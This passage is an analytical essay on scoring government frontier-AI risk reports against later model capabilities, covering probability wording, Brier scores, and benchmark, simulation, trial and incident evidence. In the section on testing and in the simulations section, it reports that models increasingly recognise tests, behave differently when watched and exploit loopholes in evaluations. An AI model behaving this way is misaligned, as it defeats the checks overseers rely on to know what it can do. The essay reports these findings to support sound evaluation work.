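# Government reports on frontier AI risk, checked against what later models could do

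## The reports and what they were written to do

Official assessments of frontier AI risk, written by governments or by experts at a government's request, describe how the most capable AI models could help weapons makers and hackers, and what those models might do if nobody controlled them. The UK published the first set in October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit led to a longer-running series, the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty governments. US intelligence and homeland security agencies have also published assessments, and the State Department commissioned one from a private company. These documents make many claims about what AI could do at the time of writing, or might be able to do by 2025 or 2030. By the end of 2026, newer models had provided evidence for or against many of those claims.

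### Frontier models and how they reach the public

*Frontier AI*, the UK Government's discussion paper for the summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 this meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, none of which would qualify now, so a sentence about frontier AI written in 2023 refers to different models than the same sentence written in 2026. The International AI Safety Report covers the wider class of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, but concentrates on the most advanced systems.

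A company builds such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents and predicts, word by word, what comes next. Its guesses are random at first and improve as it learns from its errors. This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its abilities. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model on smaller, selected data to teach it particular tasks and to make it behave as the company wants, including refusing some requests. In 2023 the UK Government estimated that developing the best models cost tens of millions of pounds in total. Since then, the steps after pre-training have become somewhat more important. The most recent International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributed much of the past year's progress to techniques applied at that point, especially letting a model use more computing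 power on intermediate steps before it answers.

Developers specify a learning process rather than writing a model's abilities by hand. The process produces hundreds of billions of numbers that they cannot usefully read, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that an ability is missing, because a better prompt, a new tool or a little inexpensive fine-tuning may bring out skills that the testers never saw. The UK Government warned in 2023 that users frequently found such skills after release. The problem had got worse by 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

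A language model on its own only responds with text. Programmers turn it into an agent with software called a scaffold, which prompts the model for a plan for reaching a goal, gives it tools such as a web browser, and has it carry out the plan step by step without human involvement. AutoGPT, the best-known agent in late 2023, was not very good. Agents of that period got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves and failed at crucial steps. Much of the argument over loss of control is about how quickly people expected agents to improve.

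A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it through an interface (an API), which allows the company to monitor use and withdraw access. Or it can publish the model's trained parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can copy and alter and that the company cannot take back. Removing the safety training from an open-weight model costs relatively little.

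The US government has also recently asked developers to restrict access to some models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after first limiting it to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyber operations. Officials can therefore know about a model for some time before the public can use it.

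### Why biology, hacking and autonomy

The UK set the summit's main subjects in advance. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the press release issued with its papers, the government named them as the misuse of AI by non-state actors, for cyber-attacks or to design bioweapons, and the loss of control over AI systems that act against human intentions or values.

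Part of what stops a would-be bioweapon maker is ignorance, and a model trained on a large share of the scientific literature can supply knowledge. The person would still need materials, equipment and the tacit knowledge that people acquire at a laboratory bench. Hacking is even closer to what language models do well, since code is text and the skill needed to find and repair flaws can also be used to exploit them. Several leading companies also openly aim to build autonomous agents that outperform human experts at most economically valuable work, while in 2023 the UK Government described keeping an AI system from pursuing goals its makers did not intend as an "unsolved research problem".

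The early documents also devote many pages to jobs, bias and false information. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the February 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Biology, hacking and autonomy are also easier to check. Testers can find out whether a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, but it is harder to tell whether AI has eroded trust in the news, because that depends on the habits of millions of people.

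### The UK papers of October 2023

The UK package had three parts, all for the same summit, and they are very different kinds of writing.

*Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes what frontier AI could do in 2023, how it might improve, and the risks of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its stated purpose was to explain why AI risk needed more research, and it concentrates on the evidence for risk. According to its publication page, an outside panel reviewed it. The reviewers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano, who disagree on much about AI risk. They only provided comments, and the department did not claim their endorsement.

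Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its staff worked on the paper from April to September 2023 and consulted more than 50 experts. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and instead offered five scenarios for 2030. The full account of those scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (Annex C), did not become public until April 2025. In it the office admitted that it had worked quickly to meet the summit date and had deliberately left out any scenario that was largely benign. The five scenarios are therefore a selection of problems to prepare for, not a fair sample of what might happen. In June 2026 the office used the same method to produce a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, and again declined to estimate how likely any scenario was.

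Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is much closer to an intelligence estimate. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as open sources, covers a short period, excludes military uses, and includes a table that ties words like "unlikely" to percentages. It predicts, for example, that generative AI is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. It is the shortest of the three papers and much easier than the others to mark right or wrong.

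### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report, and the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK first called it the State of the Science Report, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The name has changed more than once, and the report has had its current title since the first full edition.

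Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version, came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. It was the work of 75 experts over six months. The full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 and involved 96 experts. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, strong enough that Bengio added a note at the front. The results included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

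A yearly report was evidently too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced shorter Key Updates in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, and the Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, on 25 November. The second full report, which involved over 100 experts, followed on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. But every edition is mainly a synthesis of existing research, so most of its checkable claims are about what models could or could not do at the time of writing.

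No later edition or update seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026. A separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's report covers a much wider range of subjects, including human rights, child safety and the economy.

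### The American documents

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment that Congress requires by law. It covers threats worldwide, and only a small part of it is about AI. The Department of Homeland Security publishes a Homeland Threat Assessment on dangers inside the country. In 2024 it also released a report, ordered by President Biden the previous autumn, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

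Gladstone AI, a small private company, wrote its action plan under a State Department contract and published it in March 2024. The plan proposes far-reaching measures to control advanced AI.

### Whose forecasts these are

| Document | Published | Author | Status | Period covered | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | October 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Official paper, not policy | 2023 and the following years | Mostly describes, some forecasts |
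| Annex A | October 2023 | Government Office for Science | Official paper, not policy | To 2030 | Describes, sets out scenarios |
| Annex B | October 2023 | UK Government | Official assessment | To 2025 | Forecasts |
| Annex C | April 2025 (drafted 2023) | Government Office for Science | Official foresight report | To 2030 | Scenarios |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | June 2026 | Government Office for Science | Official paper, not policy | To 2030 | Scenarios |
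| Interim international report | May 2024 | Bengio and independent experts | Independent, UK-commissioned | Time of writing and coming years | Describes |
| First full international report | January 2025 | Bengio and independent experts | Independent, UK-commissioned | To December 2024, and coming years | Describes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Bengio and independent experts | Independent | Changes since January 2025 | Describes |
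| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Bengio and independent experts | Independent | Changes since January 2025 | Describes |
| Second full international report | February 2026 | Bengio and independent experts | Independent, UK-commissioned | Changes since January 2025, outlook to 2030 | Describes, with some scenarios and forecasts |
| Annual Threat Assessment | Yearly | Director of National Intelligence | Official, required by law | Mainly the year ahead | Describes, some forecasts |
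| Homeland Threat Assessment | Yearly | Department of Homeland Security | Official | Mainly the year ahead | Describes, some forecasts |
| Report on AI and weapons threats | 2024 | Department of Homeland Security | Official, ordered by the president | Time of writing and near future | Describes, recommends |
| Gladstone action plan | March 2024 | Gladstone AI | Contractor's report | Coming years | Forecasts, scenarios, recommendations |

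Several of these documents carry disclaimers, which cover different things. The UK discussion paper "does not represent government policy", and Annex A opens with a similar line. Annex B has no disclaimer of its own and uses the phrase "we assess", as intelligence reports do. A department can publish its honest reading of the evidence on AI progress without committing ministers to any course of action, and that seems to be what happened here. The UK Government announced at the time that it had "officially" published a report on the risks, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the UK the first country to formally summarise them. So it is fair to treat the claims in all three papers as the government's own analysis.

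The International AI Safety Report is independent of the governments that support it. The 2024 and 2025 disclaimers state that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any supporting government. The 2026 disclaimer softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Governments did pick the advisory panel, and several picked officials. The American nominee on the first two reports worked at the Commerce Department, and the UK sent its chief scientific adviser to the first. By 2026 the United States was no longer listed among the nominating countries. But the panel only advises, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The rules in the UK Government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) allow the report to record dissenting views where disagreement persists.

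"Government forecast" is thus a loose label for the international series. The UK commissioned it, the UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, and panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, but no government has endorsed the judgements. If one of them proves wrong, the most likely causes are the published research of the time and how the writers interpreted it. Errors in Annex B are harder to excuse because its writers could also draw on intelligence assessments. The label fits the Gladstone plan least well. The State Department paid for the plan, but it carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the department's views.

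## Turning a report's wording into a claim that can be scored

Checking an old forecast is hard because somebody first has to decide what the sentence committed its writers to. Intelligence agencies have rules meant to prevent this difficulty. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, call for falsifiable judgements with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The American equivalent, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as Intelligence Community Directive 203, calls for the likelihood, timing and nature of the outcome. Many sentences in the AI papers lack at least one of these, and whoever scores them has to supply it.

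### The procedure for a single claim

1. Copy the sentence word for word.
2. Classify it as a dated forecast, a status judgement, a trend extrapolation, a scenario or a bare "could".
3. Fix the date on which it falls due.
4. Write the resolution rule, meaning what would make the claim true and what would make it false.
5. Attach a probability, from the document's own table if it has one.
6. Look at what happened.

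The scorer checks the outcome last because a report's wording can be read in more than one way. Someone who knows how well AI could hack at the end of 2025 can easily read "fully automate" in whichever way suits their opinion of the paper. By December 2026, anyone scoring a 2023 forecast already knows the outcome, so this order alone is weak protection against bias. It helps more to take the scoring rule from the document's own text and to score both readings where the text allows two.

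The best precedent is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied about six years of reports from the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, only 60% were unconditional forecasts. Another 15% had the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and a quarter explained past or current events. About one unconditional forecast in six used a word like "could" or "might" and was not given a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the division then coded the outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded, but about a fifth of all the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear yes or no outcome, because the wording was too loose or the events were too mixed.

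Those analysts were generally trying to be as specific as possible, so papers written for a summit will probably yield a smaller share of usable claims. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), is closer to this task because it translated probability words into numbers. In that study, 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts were codable.

### Sorting the sentences

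The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (Annex B) has examples of almost every type. The scenario in the table comes from its companion, Annex A.

| Type | Example | What a scorer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Open-source models are "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Attach a probability and score it |
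| Status judgement | Ways of authenticating media, such as watermarks, are "currently unreliable" | Count the months until it became false |
| Trend extrapolation | AI will "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for unskilled attackers | Check the direction; score it only if the text supplies a date and a measure |
| Scenario | Any of the five futures for 2030 | Compare its features with events, without a score |
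| Bare "could" | By 2026 synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content | Record it as impossible to score |

Some sentences contain two claims. Annex B's sentence on open-source models also includes the prediction that they will "almost certainly improve", which was a very safe forecast in 2023. A single score for the whole sentence would let the success of this easy prediction count towards the harder claim, so the two need separate entries. The same claim can also appear more than once, because the summary of a government paper usually repeats judgements from the body. Mandel and Barnes entered only the first appearance of each judgement.

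Claims about trends tend to give a probability but no way to measure the outcome. According to Annex B, criminal use of AI "will highly likely accelerate" the frequency of scams, and its table defines "highly likely" as 80–90%. But the paper gives no starting number of scams and no way to separate those that AI caused from the rest. A scorer can say whether scams rose, but a rise alone would not show that the forecast came true.

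No outcome can contradict a claim that something "could" happen. If synthetic media turn out to be a small part of what people see online in 2026, it may still be true that they could have been a large part. The word also has no agreed strength. In a CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or a wide variety of verb forms. But leaving such claims out lets a cautious writer escape scoring altogether by never using a stronger word. Mandel and Barnes tested how much the omission mattered by treating every "could" and "might" as a 50% forecast, and their analysts' average error rose only slightly.

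### The British and American yardsticks

Annex B prints its probability yardstick once, after the conclusions. Here it is beside the American one.

| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
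| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The American "unlikely" covers 25 percentage points and the British one covers ten. An American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 42% may therefore call it unlikely, while a British colleague with the same estimate would call it a realistic possibility, which sounds much more worrying. Other bodies use other ranges. According to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO.

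The American ranges touch, so exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges leave six gaps of five points each, which together cover 30% of the scale, so there is no word for a chance of 38% or 52%. Defence Intelligence (2023), the UK military body that developed the original yardstick, said it left the gaps on purpose, "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". The current version, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), puts an "approximately" sign before most of the edges. An analyst whose estimate falls in a gap presumably rounds it to the nearest band, and nobody can later tell whether it was rounded up or down. The midpoint of the band is a reasonable guess at what the analyst meant.

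Both countries also separate likelihood from confidence, meaning how solid the evidence behind an estimate is. Annex B gives only likelihoods, so its 25–35% for automated hacking could rest on strong evidence or very little.

Several of its phrases are not on the PHIA yardstick. It predicts that criminals "will be less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware" up to 2025, but does not specify what this is less likely than. The previous sentence calls AI-assisted scams and fraud "highly likely", so "less likely" might mean anything from nearly zero to 75%. The claim that AI is "more likely" to amplify existing risks than to create new ones has the same problem, since it ranks two probabilities without giving either. Under the PHIA standards, analysts who depart from the yardstick should explain what they mean, but Annex B has no such explanation.

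One way to score these sentences is to ask readers what probability they convey. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a study by Lehner and colleagues in which analysts read loosely worded forecasts and wrote down the probabilities they inferred. The method works best with readers who do not know what happened, and it is too late to find many of them for AI in 2025, so it is safer to leave such phrases unscored.

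### How people read the words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the report meant about a 30% chance, but Kennedy found the phrase encouraging.

A printed table should prevent this sort of misunderstanding if people look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what numbers the writers had in mind. Among participants who saw only the words, best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time. Among those who saw the range in brackets beside the word, the figure was 82%. Another group could click through to the official table, but fewer than half did, and the group's estimates were not much better than those of people with no table. Annex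 B, which has its yardstick at the back, is closest to this last arrangement.

"Unlikely" did worst of the four expressions in the experiment. Readers' estimates varied more for negative phrases in general, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". The average estimate for "unlikely" also changed with context, from 22% when the word appeared alone to 29% in a sentence from an intelligence report. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with sentences from climate reports, in which the average was 44%.

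Experts have this problem too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Intelligence analysts use a much wider range of phrases than the official lists contain, and Dhami (2018) found that they may also use some listed phrases in unofficial ways. So even a report's writers may not have had the printed range in mind.

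Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that Canadian intelligence forecasts were substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretation of the probability words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that readers' interpretations agreed better with the official scheme when they saw numbers, or words and numbers together, than when they saw words alone. The UK guidance's reason for using words is that a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly do not rest on quantitative data. That concern is fair, but giving a range in brackets would address it.

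A language model used to read these reports tends to interpret probability words differently than a person would. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on eleven probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers, including for "unlikely". Their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models attach substantially different levels of uncertainty to such phrases than people do.

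Scoring should use the printed table first, because the writers chose it and can fairly be held to it. The numbers that readers supply help check how much the result depends on that choice.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a way of marking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something they did not believe. The score now named after him is, for a yes-or-no event, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

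Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* and announces *p*. Their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so they do best by announcing what they believe.

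If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster with no skill who says "30%" every morning scores 0.49 on wet days and 0.09 on dry ones, an average of 0.21. A skilled forecaster gets a lower average by giving higher probabilities before wet days and lower ones before dry days. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074 on the forecasts with clear outcomes.

The example also shows that one score proves little. An excellent forecaster who says "30%" ten times should expect about three scores of 0.49. Only a set of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were good, so combining them needs separate treatment.

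### "Unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025"

Annex B states in its paragraph on cyber-attacks: "We assess that generative AI is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025." This is one of the best-formed claims in the 2023 papers because it has a subject, an event, a probability word and a date. Scoring it still requires three decisions.

The probability is the simplest of them. The midpoint of 25–35% is 30%, so the forecast scores 0.09 if the event did not happen and 0.49 if it did. At the edges of the band the scores are 0.06 and 0.56 (for 25%) or 0.12 and 0.42 (for 35%). Other sources for the number move the result further:

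| Source of the number for "unlikely" | Probability | Score if it did not happen | Score if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers given the word alone | 22% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Readers of intelligence sentences | 29% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the Annex B range | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Midpoint of the US range | 32.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Readers of climate sentences | 44% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

All of these choices score better than 0.25 if hacking was not fully automated in time and worse if it was, so choosing among them does not change whether the score is good or bad.

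The deadline is less clear, because "by 2025" could include or exclude 2025 itself, just as work due "by Friday" may or may not be acceptable on Friday afternoon. Taken literally, it means before 2025 began, so the deadline would be 31 December 2024.

Annex B contains evidence for a later date. Its summary predicts that "by 2025" AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, and the body of the paper makes the same prediction for "the next 18 months". The writers apparently treated the two phrases as equivalent. Eighteen months from publication in October 2023 is about April 2025. (If they were counting from a draft written that summer, they would arrive back at roughly the end of 2024.)

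The end of 2025 is also a plausible date. The conclusions mention risks that will be felt "beyond 2025", as if the period under study included that whole year. The claim about synthetic media "by 2026" appears in a list of risks that could arise "by 2025", which makes sense if the list covers risks up to 31 December 2025. April 2025 has the most direct support, since it rests on the only length of time the paper gives, but any of the three dates is defensible.

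The choice of deadline affects how bold the forecast was. Suppose the writers meant 30% by the end of 2024, 14 months after publication. If the monthly chance stayed the same, the probability would reach about 37% by April 2025 and 48% by the end of that year, which their own scale calls a "realistic possibility" rather than "unlikely". Since models were improving, the true increase would probably have been larger. Scoring the sentence at 30% against the latest deadline is somewhat harsh on the writers if they had an earlier one in mind.

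The remaining word, "fully", can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the event happens once an AI system carries out one complete attack, from finding a way in to achieving the goal, while a person only names the target and starts the program. The rule has to require that the model itself plans and adapts, because computer worms have been breaking into machines without human help since the 1980s and nobody would say they settled the question. On the broad reading, AI has fully automated hacking only when it can do nearly everything skilled hackers do, without human help, against both weak and well-defended targets.

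The text partly supports both readings. Just before the forecast, the report describes AI as an aid to particular tasks, such as phishing and copying malware, and says experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection are less mature. In that context, "fully" most naturally means joining all the stages together, which is the narrow reading. But the forecast refers to "computer hacking", the whole activity, rather than "a cyber-attack", which supports the other reading. A system that does nine-tenths of the work and leaves the rest to a person fails both tests.

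Three deadlines and two meanings make six versions of the claim, but a scorer rarely needs to check them all, because a system that met the broad test would also meet the narrow one, and anything that happened by the end of 2024 had also happened by the end of 2025. The forecast held in all six versions if no AI system had completed a single attack on its own by 31 December 2025, and it failed in all six if AI could do nearly all of a hacker's work by 31 December 2024. For any result in between, the forecast held in some versions and failed in others, and an honest scorer has to report both. The check of the cyber judgements covers which of these happened.

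### How long a judgement about the present lasts

A status judgement gives no probability, so it cannot be scored by squared error. When Annex B calls AI experiments in finding vulnerabilities "significantly less mature at this stage", it is describing October 2023, and later progress cannot make it wrong about that month. But readers often keep relying on the description until the next official report appears, so they need to know how many months passed before newer evidence showed it no longer held.

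Medical researchers have measured the same thing for reviews of treatments. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews and recorded when new evidence made an update necessary. According to results quoted by Trip Database (2007), a medical search service, half of the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% were already out of date when published. Guidance on a fast-moving subject goes out of date sooner. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* found a median lifespan of 739 days for 1,182 recommendations.

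Applying this to AI requires a start date and an end date. Counting from publication shows how long the public could rely on a judgement, while counting from the evidence cut-off shows how fast the technology moved. The difference between the two can be a large share of the total time. OpenAI's o3 results, for example, arrived between the cut-off of the first full International AI Safety Report and its publication. A judgement contradicted by those results would have lasted less than two months from the cut-off and would have already been wrong when the report was published.

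A judgement counts as lasting until evidence against it becomes public, even if a company knew earlier. Some judgements will still be true on the day of the check. A scorer should record these as having lasted "at least" the number of months counted so far, because leaving them out would make the reports seem to go out of date faster than they did.

The verdict also depends on the date of the next edition. If a new edition withdrew the judgement before any model's results contradicted it, the judgement held for as long as it was the official view. If the results came first, the judgement was overtaken. If the contrary evidence was already public before the cut-off, the writers missed it, and the right verdict is "not borne out".

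Wording affects the result here as much as it does with forecasts. The statement "No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk" stops being true when strong evidence appears. That may happen months after the systems acquired the ability, or before anyone has used it to do harm. A vague judgement can remain uncontradicted for years because little would contradict it, so lasting a long time does not by itself show that the writers understood the technology well.

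## Deciding what counts as a model's later capability

Two people can disagree about whether a forecast came true because they rely on different facts about the same model, such as its high marks on a virology exam or the fact that nobody has used it to start an epidemic. Scorers can use four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest: knowledge tests, simulated tasks, controlled trials with people, and documented use in the real world. This order reflects only how close each kind comes to what the forecasts are about, so a careful simulation may still be worth more than a badly run trial.

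### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test, or benchmark, asks a model a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it allows comparisons between models released years apart. A high score on questions that were not in the model's training data shows that it can supply the information on request. That may settle a claim about a model's knowledge, but most of the official claims are about what somebody could do with a model.

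Scores are often too high because the questions were in the training data and the model memorised the answers. The best-documented case is the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Bengio's First Key Update cites an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. The update also cites a study in which scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose this contamination, so outsiders can rarely correct for it. Models can also often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut.

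Many tests have also become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, reports that the model reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests. Anthropic had to rely more on performance trends and on the opinions of staff who had used the model, and it admitted that these opinions were subjective.

### Simulated tasks

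A simulation can test whether a model can carry out a long series of steps, which a quiz cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an imitation company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute, which tests frontier models for the government, estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.

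The imitation network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once someone gave it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Simulations can also make a model look weaker than it is. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. A higher cap would probably have produced more than three successes. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office-computing part. The failure is therefore poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

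Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have used scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than testing before release found. An agent working alone may also fail at a point where a human partner could easily have helped it. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

If a better prompt later improves the same model's performance, it makes sense to date the ability from the model's release, because any user could have written that prompt then. If the improvement needed a tool that did not exist at release, the ability should date from when the tool became available.

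### Trials with people

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI and others to use only ordinary tools, then compare how many succeed. This is the most direct way to measure uplift. It also avoids relying on people's own judgement of how much AI helps them, which is poor. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them more productive.

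*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, using a low-risk stand-in. Half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half also had the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

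Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, so the result is a useful check on those scores. Experts write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

But the trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warned against treating the result as a worst case, because the participants were not skilled at prompting and newer tools had already appeared. The paper is dated 18 February 2026,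 and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six days later.

Many trials are smaller or involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had one group of 10 people and another of 47, and all the work was on computers. Others lack a proper comparison group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, who wrote research plans in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

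### Real-world use

Evidence of what a model did outside a test avoids disputes about whether the test was realistic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. Evidence like this is hard to dismiss because people outside the company had to examine the flaw to fix it.

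Evidence about attackers is much less clear. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers can rarely be confident from incident reports that AI caused a change in attacks. Recorded attacks may rise only because defenders have become better at noticing them. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies monitoring their own customers, which misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. For biological weapons, much of the relevant information is classified, and testing real weapons could break national law or the treaties that ban them.

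### "Could not rule out" and "can"

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They had not established that the models could do so. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. OpenAI also described the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent as precautionary.

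The phrase "could not rule out" reflects how companies test. Suppose a developer gives a model a task that is easier than making a weapon. If the model fails even though the developer has tried hard to get the best out of it, the developer has good grounds for ruling out the harder task. If the model passes, the developer can't rule out the harder task on this evidence, but nobody has shown that the model can do it. The phrase therefore leaves open whether the model's true ability is above or below the threshold.

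A later statement has the same limit. Anthropic "treats" Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, while admitting that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. This is a decision about safeguards, which a company could sensibly make even if it thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the ability, because the possible harm is so great.

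Such statements still have some use in scoring. If a government report had claimed that testing ruled out this kind of help, a developer's failure to rule it out would be good evidence against the report. That failure would not be enough to confirm a forecast that AI would enable novices to build weapons.

### Which date counts

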